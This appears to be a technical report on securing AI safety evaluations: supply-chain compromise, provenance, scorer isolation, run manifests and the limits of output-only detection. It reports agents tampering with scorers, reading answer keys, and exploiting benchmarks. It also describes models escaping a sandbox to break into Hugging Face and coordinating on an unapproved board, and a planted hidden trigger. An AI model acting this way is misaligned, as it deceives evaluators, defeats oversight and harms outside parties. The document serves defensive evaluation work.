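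The maintainers had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. They believe the attacker may have used a credential that still worked to copy the new ones.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attacker disguised the moved tags by giving each malicious commit the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced, so the project's history looked normal at first sight. Lines 4 to 105 of the altered 204-line start script stole passwords and keys, and the rest ran the ordinary scan, so users saw the output they expected. Neither account reports that the attacker changed any scan results, but the theft alone would be serious on an evaluator's machine, which may hold the HMAC key for the corpus.

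Whether a user received malicious code depended on how they referred to Trivy:

| Reference | Result during the attack |
|---|---|
| Image tag 0.69.4, 0.69.5, 0.69.6 or "latest" | Malicious image |
| Digest of an image from before the attack | Original image |
| Version tag of trivy-action, except 0.35.0 | Malicious add-on |
| Commit hash of trivy-action from after 9 April 2025 | Original add-on |
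| Commit hash of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 | Original add-on, which could fetch the malicious setup-trivy |

The last row shows a pinned component that depends on an unpinned one. The older trivy-action commits were genuine, but they called setup-trivy by a tag that the attacker had moved. A scanner image that downloads an unpinned detector at startup has the same weakness.

The advisory counts users who referred to images by digest as unaffected. That holds if they chose the digest before the attack. An evaluator who recorded the digest of the "latest" tag during the attack would have pinned the malicious image, and every later comparison would have matched.

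Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) says Docker Hub users were at risk from the evening of 19 March to the early morning of 23 March. The attacker pointed "latest" to malicious contents again at 03:26 UTC on 20 March, after Aqua Security's first cleanup. The advisory's exposure table says the first episode ended at 21:42 UTC on 19 March. A user who pulled "latest" on the morning of 20 March would therefore appear safe according to the table but exposed according to Docker, and could use a logged digest to check whether the image they pulled was malicious.

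Whether that search finds a match can depend on which type of digest was logged. Docker's notice lists one digest for each malicious tag, while the advisory also lists separate digests for individual processor types (platform manifest digests). Someone who ran 0.69.4 on an Intel processor and logged only the platform manifest digest would have found no match in Docker's list.

GitHub has a setting that makes a release immutable, so nobody can change it afterwards. The maintainers of trivy-action credit this setting with protecting version 0.35.0. However, according to Aqua Security, GitHub also showed the label "Immutable" beside the altered tags, possibly because the attacker had published immutable releases after moving the tags. The maintainers then could not recreate those tags under their old names.

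### Signed provenance

A matching digest shows that two images are the same, but not who built them or whether they are safe. Docker Hub accepted the malicious Trivy images because the attackers uploaded them with Aqua Security's credentials, and according to Docker, the uploads looked no different from the company's normal activity. Docker's notice recommends pinning images by digest and checking their signed provenance, a record of who built an image, when, and from what source code.

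in-toto defines a format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies its subject by digest and makes a claim about it, for example that a certain build service produced it from a certain commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build, called provenance, should contain, and grades the build service. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps.

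Sigstore handles the signatures. A build job proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that names the job and is valid for a few minutes. The job signs the image's digest, and Sigstore records the signature and the time in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived signing key to steal. To verify an image, the evaluator checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and the log entry. The identity check is essential because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name.

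In the Trivy case, the attacker uploaded images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub, and the project had no GitHub releases with those numbers. A user who required provenance from Trivy's build process should have been able to reject both images.

Version 0.69.4 is a harder case because the attacker made the project's real release process build it. The advisory lists a signature among the objects published with that image, so a check of the signer's name might well have passed. Even a level 3 build service working correctly would have recorded the right project. The maintainers also tell users to check the time of signing. In the log, the signatures on version 0.69.2 are dated 1 March, before the attack. This check is useful only after someone has discovered and dated the attack.

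An evaluator can accept results only if they pass these checks. NVIDIA's *Evidence Ingest (GP2)* describes software that does this for test results from computer clusters. The software downloads each bundle of results by digest and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the registry before recording anything. The checking step has no permission to write to the results store, so a malicious bundle that took over that step could not alter stored results. If the signer is not on an approved list, the results appear in the overview but do not count towards its conclusions.

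The documentation also states which fields the signature covers. The software version and test time come from the signed data, but whoever submits a bundle can supply the run's identifier, which the software records without verification. Readers of a signed safety result also need to know which fields are signed, because a signature on a file of scores does not authenticate a description that somebody added later.

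### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets the same bytes. Independent parties can then build a scanner and compare their digest with the published one. If the digests match, the published image came from that source, and users no longer have to trust the publisher's build machine.

Most image builds are not reproducible by default. Minimus' *Tags and digests*, documentation from a container image vendor, says that building the same image twice gives two different digests. Files in the layers carry their creation times, and the build may download whatever library versions are newest that day. To get identical bytes, developers have to fix the times, the library versions and the order of the files. NVIDIA's software uses no clock or random numbers when it produces its summary files, so identical input always gives byte-identical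 output.

Reproducible builds might have exposed the malicious Trivy 0.69.4. The release process fetched the attacker's code from another site during the build, rather than from the project's main branch. If Trivy's builds were reproducible, anyone who rebuilt the version from the main branch would have got a different digest from the published one. The maintainers list people who built Trivy from source as unaffected, along with users of its official package on Homebrew, a software distribution service that also builds from source.

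A matching rebuild does not show that the source code is harmless. If an attacker gets a faulty detector past the reviewers and into the main branch, every independent build will contain that detector and have the same digest.

### Version pinning in BlackIce

Kaplan and colleagues built BlackIce, an image containing 14 red-teaming tools, each pinned to a specific version. They modelled it on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with a standard set of security tools. Besides garak, BlackIce includes Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Promptfoo, which writes attacks for a particular application. Users can run the image on their own computer or on a cloud service.

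The tools come from PyPI and npm, which are public package collections, and from the developers' code repositories. Most of the command-line tools have their own environments, but the tools that users program in Python share one, where a single requirements file resolves conflicts between library versions. Changing that file to suit a new tool could therefore alter PyRIT's behaviour without changing its version number.

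Pinning the tools does not necessarily pin the libraries they depend on. Two people who build BlackIce from the same build file a year apart may get the same garak version with different supporting libraries, unless the file pins those too. Using the same finished image avoids this. Kaplan and colleagues give the image's name on Docker Hub but no digest, so a team repeating an assessment needs to get the digest from whoever ran it.

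Changes users make to a tool during the build can also affect the results. For example, Kaplan and colleagues suggest changing CyberSecEval to give the target a system prompt about security during the benchmark. A target with that prompt may refuse more attacks.

### Scans without a verdict

Pinning a scanner also preserves its faults. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, three scanners that search model files for harmful code. Fickling is also one of the tools in BlackIce. These scanners send no prompts, but the study measured how often a scanner gives no verdict, which matters for prompt scanners as well.

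The test corpus had 170 artificial files in formats that can run code when opened. Lan and colleagues grouped the files into 145 families so that copies with different names would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 consisted of deliberately damaged files with no correct answer. Running each of the three scanners on every file took 510 executions.

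| Scanner | Verdicts on the 135 malicious or harmless families | Malicious families flagged | Harmless families flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit 0.2.52 | 135 (100%) | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Fickling 0.1.12 | 110 (81.5%) | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 |
| ModelScan 0.8.6 | 67 (49.6%) | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, so its precision and recall over those verdicts were both 100%. But it did not finish analyzing 48 of the 70 malicious families. A harness that treated unfinished scans as clean would have missed all 48, and ModelScan's recall over all 70 would have been 22/70, or 31%. Both other scanners flagged all 48, but their warnings are less informative than this suggests, because Fickling also flagged every harmless family on which it gave a verdict and ModelAudit flagged 92% of the harmless families. Lan and colleagues point out that the flagged harmless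 files contained constructs that can run code, so a cautious user might want those warnings anyway.

A scorer in a red-team run can fail in the same way, for instance when a judge model returns an empty answer. Suppose the scorer in the invented run gave no verdict on 80 of the 400 responses. The 48 successes would be 12.0% of all attempts but 15.0% of the 320 with a verdict. Two teams with the same image and the same responses could therefore report different rates if their harnesses treat missing verdicts differently. A report should state how many attempts have no verdict.

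Lan and colleagues published a frozen bundle of the whole experiment. It contains the raw output of all 510 executions, the SHA-256 hash of every test file, the scanner versions and the reviewed judgement on each result. Its metadata include hashes of the corpus list and the judgement file. A program calculates the published figures from these materials, so outsiders can check the calculations without running a scanner.

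Rerunning the scanners is less certain to give the same results. The paper identifies the scanners by version number and warns that their supporting software may change. Lan and colleagues also did not keep details of the processor, memory or storage, which could matter because each scanner had a time limit. ModelScan had 60 seconds per file, and 95% of its scans took no more than 16.26 seconds, so time limits can explain few of its unfinished scans in this experiment. On a machine four times as slow, however, the slowest 5% would take more than 65 seconds and exceed the limit, so the same scanner with the same digest would return fewer verdicts.

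## Keeping the scorer out of reach of the system being tested

A chatbot only returns text, so it has little opportunity to change the corpus or the scanner. An agent can run commands, edit files and often use the internet, and it starts after the harness has finished its checks. Suppose the target in the invented run is an agent, and the harness verifies every file at 9:00. At 9:40 the agent edits the scorer so that it counts fewer responses as successful attacks. This lowers the reported attack success rate, but the corpus still matches its list of hashes. The image digest also matches, because changing files inside a running container does not change the image.

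An agent can also get a false result without editing anything. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. NIST analysed transcripts of Cybench runs and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which the older o3 had. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. These shortcuts make a model look better at hacking, and so more dangerous, than it is, whereas the agent that edits the scorer in the invented run makes itself look safer.

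### Controls before, during and after the run

The harness can give the agent a fresh workspace for every task by copying the task's files into a new folder or container and deleting it afterwards. Nothing the agent changed or left behind in one task can then affect the next.

Test material that the agent needs should be read-only, and the agent's user account should not be able to change that. Reference answers and scoring rules should be kept out of the workspace, because the agent can still read a read-only file. The evaluator should also block network access, except to addresses the task requires.

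Scoring should happen in a separate environment. When the agent stops, the harness copies the agent's finished work to a second container that the agent could never reach. An unmodified copy of the scorer, which the evaluator has checked against its hash, computes the result there. If the agent has edited a scorer in its own workspace, the edit doesn't affect the score.

The agent's work still enters the scoring environment, so the evaluator has to treat it as potentially hostile. If the work is a program, it should run separately from the scorer, or it could interfere with the scoring. If the scorer is a judge model, the work may contain text meant to influence the verdict.

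An access log records which files the agent opened, so it can show that the agent read an answer key. A hash check would miss this because reading a file does not change its hash. The harness can also rehash all protected files after the agent stops, but this check, like the one on the corpus, misses any file that the agent changed and then restored.

Some shortcuts leave every protected file unchanged. An agent that can read the tests for a programming task may write a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting such behaviour: looking for edits to the test files, running extra tests the agent has not seen, and asking a judge model. The judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models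 from leading developers on tasks whose shortcuts include skipping verification steps and inferring answers from nearby metadata, neither of which a hash comparison would detect.

### Four protection regimes in RewardHackingAgents

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how much protection some of these controls give. Their agents edit code to improve a machine-learning model's score on held-out test data. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, classifying images, and classifying the sentiment of texts as positive or negative. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, starts in a fresh workspace.

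The experiment covers two ways of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training process reads the held-out data or its labels. The test software hashes the evaluation script, logs file access and compares the reported score with a trusted reference score.

A difference between the two scores counts as cheating only with evidence from the hash or the log, because scores can differ for innocent reasons. Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that edited nothing. With the evaluation code left editable, the scores still differed in 7 of 120 episodes for one model and 4 of 120 for the other, and the detectors classified none of these as cheating.

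A scripted attacker then tried both routes under four protection regimes, in 120 episodes per regime and model:

| Regime | Code that computes the score | Test data during training | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | Copy the agent can edit | Open | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | Pristine copy outside the workspace | Open | 0% | 100% |
| train_deny | Copy the agent can edit | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
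| full_locked | Pristine copy outside the workspace | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

Each defence alone left one route completely open, and combining them closed both. The results were the same for both models, as expected of a scripted attack. With the defences combined, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 3%. That interval applies only to these scripted attacks, and a different attack might succeed every time.

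Despite its name, evalhashlock protects the score by running the pristine copy of the evaluation script. The hash only reveals that somebody changed the script.

Atinafu and Cohen also tested two unscripted agent designs, in 240 episodes per regime and model. The prompt asked the agents to improve the score and did not mention tampering. The agents attempted evaluator tampering in 50% of episodes. Every attempt succeeded where the evaluation code was editable, and none succeeded where the pristine copy computed the score. The log recorded no attempts at leakage, although it can miss files opened by a separate program that the agent's code starts.

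The paper's text gives a single tampering rate of 50% for the two designs together, so it is unclear whether both tampered. The rate would also be 50% if one design tampered in all its episodes and the other in none. In that case the figure would reflect the choice of designs, and an evaluator who used only one would see either 100% or 0%.

The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a version of Qwen with 7 billion. Both are far weaker than the agents that evaluators test today. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy programming, but the edits often left reported scores well above the true ones. The frequencies are weak evidence about a stronger agent, which might tamper less often or also look for the test data. A pristine copy protects equally well whatever the model's size,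 provided the agent cannot get out of its workspace. Atinafu and Cohen excluded such escapes from their study.

Locking the evaluator increased the median runtime of the unscripted agents by 25–31%, while blocking the test data alone added a few per cent. Using both measures added about 2% with the control agent, so most of the added runtime arises when an agent keeps editing code and triggering new evaluations.

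### The Berkeley audit of eight benchmarks

Many published agent tests do not isolate their scoring. A University of California, Berkeley team led by doctoral student Hao Wang built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight widely used benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

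One of the eight was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. According to *Every Model Cheats*, the Berkeley agent scored 100% there by making every test register as passed. The team attributes the results to a systemic failure of isolation, meaning that the agent could influence the system that scored it.

The audit shows what an agent can do when its builders want it to cheat, but not that the models on these leaderboards earned their scores that way. Ordinary agents do also exploit visible scorers. Buntz cites 2025 work in which METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring, with rates as high as 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

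Wang also hosts BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses before anyone runs them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that BenchJack found at least one major flaw in each of the ten benchmarks it audited. The tool can also alternate between proposing exploits and repairing them. Within three rounds, this brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on benchmarks without fatal design flaws. Developers would have to redesign the other benchmarks, because repairing individual tasks is not enough.

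### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a safety test. OpenAI was running several advanced models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark from another group of Berkeley researchers, and had deliberately lowered the models' guardrails against cyberattacks. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, report that the models exploited a vulnerability to leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

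*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, despite having separate workspaces. When agents share what they have found, a test's tasks are no longer independent measurements.

Doan and Anderson write that the agents were looking for test answers, but Faisal writes that they were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. If deceiving the scorer was their main aim, putting the answers out of reach might not have removed their reason for breaking out.

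ExploitGym's developers had expected models to take shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. Jingxuan He, one of the developers, told Bloomberg that earlier cheating had stayed within the sandbox and the code supplied for the tasks. Detecting cheating inside a benchmark can invalidate a score, but it does not protect outsiders. He wants developers to prove mathematically that a model cannot attack the software around it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a cybersecurity nonprofit, recommends better monitoring and control of agents because sandboxes alone are not enough.

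The agents also entered a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal. The account reportedly held material related to CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same researchers, and whoever set it up had reportedly left it open to anyone on the internet. An evaluator who relied on that copy as an unaltered scorer would have had no protection against tampering.

### How often current agents cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating in its hacking tests if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models examined did so. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, so an evaluator cannot rely on an agent's own account. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, the results it reports contain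 no undetected cheating.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a broader measurement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and board games. Most categories contain a planted clue that leads to something the agent should not use. For instance, an agent that has to work out where a photograph was taken may notice that the image data mention a file with the coordinates. Noticing this is acceptable, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

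The overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then looked for a colleague's files. It wrote that it should not look at or copy the colleague's work, but opened the file in its next action. The file did not change, so a hash comparison would have missed the read, but an access log would have recorded it.

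Phan and colleagues found that telling agents to do their own work can reduce cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after such a reminder. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, co-author Mantas Mazeika says instructions can sometimes manage the problem, but warns that more capable models may find unintended ways around them. A permission setting can stop an agent from opening a file even if it ignores an instruction not to.

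Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Faisal and iAfrica report much lower rates from it for several models:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% (without the sycophancy category) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
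| GPT Astra | 47% (version 6) | 0.8% (version 6.2) |

### Why CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker disagree

The two tests measure different behaviour. CheatBench mostly measures whether an agent seeks out forbidden reference material when the task is hard to do honestly. Gray Swan's test counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of its examples, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An agent could be careful with other people's files and still read a planted answer key.

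The averages are also calculated differently. CheatBench gives each category equal weight. In the sycophancy category, the score measures how far the model's estimates move towards the user's views. In software engineering, a task counts as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

With so few scenarios, chance has some influence. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The CheatBench rate of 11.2% is above that range, so sampling error in Gray Swan's figure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

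The harness can make a larger difference. Phan and colleagues ran six models in their developers' harnesses and in a general one, Terminus-2. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, at 51.7% and 49.2%, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. Two teams testing the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses could therefore disagree about how often it cheats.

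The tests also used different versions of Astra and Fable. A real improvement may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's own tests give little evidence of a large improvement. In documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also reports that the newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, which might lead a model to behave better. In CheatBench, however, agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty did not cheat less often.

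Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, and it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rankings of the two tests broadly agree, with Claude Opus 5.5 near the honest end and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at the other. Evaluators can't apply either test's rates to their own tests. Even if Gray Swan's 0.8% carried over, an evaluator could expect about three gamed tasks in a run of 400. Evaluators therefore need to isolate the scorer even for the models with the lowest rates.

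### Finding harmful edits among ordinary changes

Hash comparisons are suited to files that should stay the same. Self-improving agents, however, are meant to rewrite the software that runs them, which may also contain the code that scores and selects new versions. Every round of improvement changes the hashes, so an auditor has to judge whether each edit is legitimate. A team reviewing a scanner update before approving a new digest has a similar task.

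Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested how well AI models make this judgement. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had the model GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair changed the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated a requirement, such as using the correct data or reporting the calculated score. The models being tested had to decide whether a given edit was tampering and, in a harder task, find the tampering within the whole change.

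| Auditor | Correct verdicts on a given edit | Tampering found in the whole change | Harmless inserted edits flagged | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

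The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering because it flagged almost everything. GPT 5.6 Sol, which had written the edits, had the highest detection rate in the search. The matched pairs reduce the risk that it merely recognised its own style, since it wrote the harmless edits too.

These rates would cause problems in practice because most edits are honest. If 10 of 1,000 edits were tampering and an auditor performed as GPT 5.6 Sol did, it would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 92 of the other 990. Roughly one warning in eleven would be real. The inserted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms. A human reviewer could check the hundred or so warnings, but the auditor would probably still miss one harmful edit.

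Wang and colleagues then used GPT 5.6 Luna to audit published runs of five self-improving systems. It flagged tampering in 18.3% of rounds for AFlow, 29.6% for ScientistOne, 63.1% for DGM, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS. The best-performing version often had flagged changes in its ancestry, so later versions inherited the suspect code. These findings are unconfirmed because the changes have no verified labels and the same auditor flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in the controlled test. The study's definition of tampering also includes unintentional changes, such as a programming mistake that makes a system record a false score.

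## The run manifest and what its hashes cover

An evaluator who has hashed the corpus, logged the scanner's image digest and kept a pristine copy of the scorer has several separate records, but none of them shows which score came from which combination of parts. A run manifest does. It is a file that lists the hash or version of every component used in one safety run, along with the settings and the result. (It is separate from a container's image manifest.)

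The invented run, in which 48 of 400 prompts succeeded, could have this manifest, with each hash cut to its first six characters:

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | 2026-03-10-a, 09:00 to 11:02 UTC | Harness |
| Corpus | Version 1.0.0, 400 items, hash 5d1c07 | Harness, from the copy in memory |
| Scanner | Platform manifest digest 91fe3a | Container software on the host |
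| Scorer | Release 2.3, hash c07b42, threshold 0.5 | Harness, from the values in effect |
| Target model | "assistant-large", version of 1 February | Provider's reply |
| System prompt | Hash 3e88d1 | Harness, from the text it sends |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, one attempt per prompt | Harness, from the requests it sends |
| Network policy | Target's address only; a test connection elsewhere failed at 08:58 | Harness, by trying |
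| Transcript | Hash a94f60 | Harness |
| Result | 48 of 400 (12.0%), none without a verdict | Scorer |
| Not covered | Model weights, chat template and safety filters | On the provider's servers |

The evaluator puts the whole file into canonical form and authenticates it with one HMAC or digital signature. Separate signatures would let somebody recombine genuine parts. Suppose the evaluator also tests the same model with a stricter system prompt and gets a result of 4.0%. If the prompt's hash and the result were signed separately, a member of the product team could attach the 4.0% to the more permissive prompt, and both signatures would still be valid. A single signature over the whole file becomes invalid if anybody moves an entry.

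Most values in the manifest are known before the run begins, so the harness can record them first, compare them with an approved list and stop if any differ. After the run, it adds the end time, the transcript hash and the result, then authenticates the finished file.

Without a manifest, the evaluator would report an attack success rate of 12.0% for assistant-large, and the run with the stricter prompt would appear under the same name at 4.0%. A reader would know which model the evaluator tested but not which system, because the system also includes the prompt, the settings and any filters.

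The third column is there because the entries are not equally reliable. The harness computed the corpus hash itself, but it copied the model's version from the provider's reply.

Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, describes working software that uses a manifest to run language models on the user's own machine. The manifest gives the expected size and SHA-256 hash of the model file, and the program does not start the model unless both match. The program also removes environment variables that could override the declared settings. Afterwards it can save a record of the hashes and arguments in effect. Fisa warns that a matching hash does not show that the manifest is accurate. The record is unsigned and comes from the same program whose behaviour it describes, so it proves nothing to a third party.

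### DIB-Bench: altered systems and unaltered scores

A manifest would be less necessary if evaluators could tell from a system's answers that somebody had changed it. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested this with a benchmark called DIB-Bench. They compared an unaltered system with six altered versions, each with one change:

- model: a different model from the declared one
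- prompt: an unauthorised instruction in the system prompt
- tools: a description that makes a restricted tool appear safe
- retrieval: an overriding instruction in the documents the system looks up, or in its rules for doing so
- dependencies: a change to the recorded supporting software
- postprocessing: a change to the text after the model has written it

Each of the seven versions answered 120 artificial tasks covering factual questions, policy decisions, tool choice, keeping secrets, and planted check prompts called canaries. Su and colleagues used three pairs of declared and substituted models with three random seeds each, which gave nine runs and 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 scored examples.

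Four evaluators saw only the outputs. Two were sets of rules, of which the strict set was harder on answers in the wrong format. The other two were language models acting as judges. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each accepted:

| Version of the system | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
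| Prompt | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Dependencies | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Postprocessing | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean of the six altered versions | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Unaltered minus that mean | 9.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 5.6 |

A judge can be right to accept an altered system's output. The dependency change left the answers almost unchanged, and a judge that approved them was correct to do so. However, that approval does not show that the system itself is still the same.

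The evaluators noticed changes where the tasks happened to test the changed behaviour. Under the standard rules, acceptance of the postprocessing change fell to 0% on tasks about keeping secrets and to 44% on policy tasks. Acceptance of the tool change fell to 64% on tasks about choosing tools. Most other tasks showed no sign of either change.

A large drop in the model's ability also showed in the scores, as only 38.3% of outputs passed the strict rules when Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, a model more than four times its size. Substitution can also raise a score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8% under the standard rules, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% when it replaced that model.

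Raising the pass mark to 90% acceptable outputs did not solve the problem. The standard rules still pass four of the six altered versions. The strict rules reject all six, but they also reject the unaltered system, because only 85.4% of its outputs are acceptable under them.

Two public benchmarks gave similar results. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, the standard rules accepted 99.9% of the altered systems' outputs and 100% of the unaltered system's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they accepted 27.6% of the altered systems' outputs and 27.7% of the unaltered system's. A third test used only 16 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. The unaltered agent completed seven, the one with the altered prompt completed eight, and the one with the 1.5B model completed four.

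### How many outputs a test would need

Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every evaluator that sees only outputs. Call the unaltered system A and the altered one B. For a given input x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of outputs. It is 0 if the two behave identically on x and 1 if they never give the same output. The output shift is the average distance over the inputs that the test draws from:

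ε = average of TV(A(x), B(x))

Now let a test T look at N independent inputs and outputs and then decide whether the system is altered. Its advantage is how much more often it answers "altered" for B than for A, and this cannot exceed Nε:

|Pr(T answers "altered" for B) − Pr(T answers "altered" for A)| ≤ Nε

The proof has two steps. One input-output pair distinguishes the two systems by at most ε, because both systems receive inputs from the same source. Over independent samples these distances at most add up, so N samples distinguish the systems by at most Nε.

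Suppose two systems are deterministic and their answers differ on one prompt in 2,000, so that ε = 0.0005. With 400 randomly drawn prompts, the advantage is at most 400 × 0.0005 = 0.2. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unaltered systems can therefore flag at most 25% of altered ones. This bound is close to the real limit, because the chance that the 400 prompts include at least one on which the systems differ is 1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰, or about 18%.

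If ε is 0, the advantage is 0 however many outputs the evaluator collects. If ε is greater than 0, a test can distinguish the systems with an error of at most δ using about (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) samples, which is roughly 2,950 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. This second result assumes the tester already knows which outputs to count, so it is less useful to someone looking for an unknown change.

A hidden trigger can cause almost no shift in behavior on ordinary tasks. Su and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only if the user's message contained a certain word. On ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made the same decisions as the unaltered one. On 58 prompts containing the word, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. Su and colleagues conclude that harm rises with a model's capability, although three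 models from two families are limited evidence for a trend.

They also conclude from the identical decisions that ε was 0, which the data don't establish. A system that differed on 2% of inputs would still match on all 120 tasks about 9% of the time. The other models were not perfect matches either, since Su and colleagues report only that agreement was at least 96.6% for all three.

The bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the test's distribution. An evaluator who tries other inputs may find the trigger, but the paper estimates that this takes at least 1/ρ attempts on average, where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. If one input in 10,000 contains it, the average is at least 10,000 attempts. An evaluator can detect the change from a hash of the system prompt without trying any inputs.

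### Whether stronger judges do worse

The paper's title is based on the rise in mean acceptance from 88.6% for the standard rules to 89.3% for Qwen3-8B and 94.1% for GPT-5-nano. The first increase, 0.7 points, is weak evidence because the 95% confidence intervals for the individual changes extend up to 2.9 points either way. The sequence also leaves out the strict rules, which had a mean acceptance of 73.1%.

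Mean acceptance is a poor measure of how well an evaluator notices changes, because a lenient judge accepts more of everything. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison. Qwen3-8B separated the unaltered system from the altered ones by 10.6 points, slightly more than the standard rules did. Only GPT-5-nano did worse, with 5.6 points. The claim about stronger judges therefore depends on one model, which Su and colleagues ran at minimal reasoning effort. Nearly half of that model's higher acceptance comes from the postprocessing change alone.

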